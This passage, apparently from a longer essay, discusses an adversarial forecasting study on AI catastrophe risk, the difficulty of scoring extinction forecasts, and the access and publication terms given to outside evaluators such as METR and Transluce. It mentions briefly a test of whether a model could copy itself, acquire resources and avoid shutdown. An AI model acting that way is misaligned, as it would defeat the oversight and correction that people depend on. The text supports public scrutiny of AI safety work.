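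*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the worried participants. The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. Moderators attended most of these calls, and most of the sceptics also questioned AI-risk experts in three group sessions.

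| | Sceptics | Worriers |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate, before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate, after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

Measured in odds, the worriers' median was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Even that narrowing overstates how far the two groups persuaded each other. Six worriers lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

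The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, and its absence would reassure the worriers. Yet on average the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of one worrier and one sceptic only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the other good questions mattered to just one camp. Worriers would be swayed by how alignment research went, and sceptics by the appearance of lethal technologies or an AI that did harm by seeking power.

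The two camps disagreed much less about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for sceptics, 88% for worriers). Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, and the worriers gave 40%. They differed over timing. The median worrier expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. They differed because the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worriers from the observation that cleverer species have often wiped out others.

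Rosenberg and colleagues cite Kunda and other research on motivated reasoning when they consider why extensive discussion changed so little. Their result doesn't show that motivated reasoning was the cause. Both groups could summarise the opposing case well, and honest people with different priors have no reason to converge if they exchange only arguments that both sides already know.

Some of the details could equally reflect motivated reasoning or an honest disagreement. The sceptics' 30% estimate might suggest that they weren't avoiding bad news, but a disaster several centuries away is easy to accept because it wouldn't affect them or their children. The worriers who cited new government interest may have judged it correctly, but they may also have wanted to believe that their warnings were working. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would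 change their minds. The researchers think this is mainly because trusted peers would have had good reasons, though loyalty would produce the same result.

The cruxes may eventually provide a better test. In one of the report's illustrations, a sceptic whose estimate is 1% says that a yes to her question would raise it to 3.4% and a no would lower it to 0.4%. If the answer is yes and she then finds reasons to disregard the question, that will be better evidence of a motive than anything from the eight weeks of discussion.

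Nobody seems to have repeated the project with new participants in 2025 or 2026. Small shifts are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participating scholars whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Bets that nobody can collect

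Forecasters usually learn from being scored, and betting makes wishful thinking cost them money. Neither works for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast or collect on the bet. If anyone is alive to calculate the scores, a forecaster who gave extinction a 0% chance will get a perfect one, and a forecaster who said 10% will do worse.

One way round this is to pay the worrier first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. This is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so Yudkowsky's side is attractive only to someone who can't get money more cheaply. A worrier with savings that earn 3% above inflation could spend $100 of those instead. She would then be $147 poorer in 2030 rather than $200, and if the world ended she would owe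 nothing either way. The bet is a bad deal for her however sure she is of doom, so her refusal would not show that she doubts her own warnings.

A common substitute is to score people on near-term indicators, such as the METR question. This rewards real knowledge about AI, but nobody scores the step from the indicator to extinction. A forecaster could be excellent at predicting what models will do next year and still repeat her friends' estimate of the extinction risk. Even on the indicators, she may score best by copying the crowd's median, which is hard to beat, and whatever she alone had noticed would then be lost. Organisers can reduce copying by hiding the crowd's figure until she has answered, or by paying her only for improving on it.

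In 2021, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed a different substitute called reciprocal scoring. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster according to how closely she predicts the other group's median. If she believes the other group is trying hard to find the truth, her best guess at their median is her own best estimate of the truth. The organisers can pay her immediately, even for a question about 2100.

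The method fails when a participant knows something about the other group besides its skill. Suppose she has good reason to put the risk at 5%, but expects the others to say 0.5%. She will earn most by saying 0.5%. If they reason the same way about her group, both groups could keep saying 0.5% after most of their members have stopped believing it. Worried groups could keep repeating an exaggerated figure for the same reason. Organisers who also ask for each person's own estimate can at least see whether it differs from the prediction, although they can reward only the prediction.

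### What outside evaluators may see and publish

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders review their safety work from the inside. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six people from METR. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, including METR, each with its own agreement. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory and one of the four, detailed its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research, another of the four, was to have a larger team there for longer. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, also with restricted access.

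| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Veto | Anthropic can't block a report | Transluce controls its report, but may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
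| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model designs; METR may say whether it finds them justified | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may say whether they affected its conclusions |
| Delays | METR published a report a week after its team finished work | OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask for a delay |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment |

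In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Critics told NPR that the pilot was much narrower (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the company had fallen short of its pledge. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators.

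The rule on internal models may be the most important difference, because the employees who spoke to Mills were worried about unreleased models. Transluce could find something alarming in such a model and be unable to tell the public. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but outsiders will have to trust that committee. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what it could not examine.

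Redactions can have a similar effect even where no veto exists. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full text, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, which is still better than relying on the company's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from conclusions taken on trust, because the methods for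 measuring these risks are too immature for outsiders to trust a verdict without seeing the evidence.

METR (2026) set a useful precedent when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between the two versions. Readers can compare them and judge whether better evidence changed the verdict or the reviewer only softened its wording.

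Neither METR nor Transluce takes a fee, so they avoid one of the pressures that Murrie's experts faced. Other pressures remain, because the companies choose which organisations to admit, and OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with deeper access, on terms it has yet to settle with OpenAI, which gives it a reason to avoid annoying the company.

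Friendship is harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, and that rules like those for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself. He may be right about the rules, but many people who can assess an advanced model know someone who builds one, so a strict rule might leave the work to people who can't tell when a company is misleading them. Social ties can also bias a reviewer in opposite directions, because she may want to be lenient to her friends at a company and still share her other friends' fear of what it is building.

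Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced its partnership with the consulting firm in September, acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would benefit if customers believed the models were safe. Applied to AI, the system that worked in Gujarat would require AI companies to pay into a common fund and accept whichever qualified evaluator an outside body sent.
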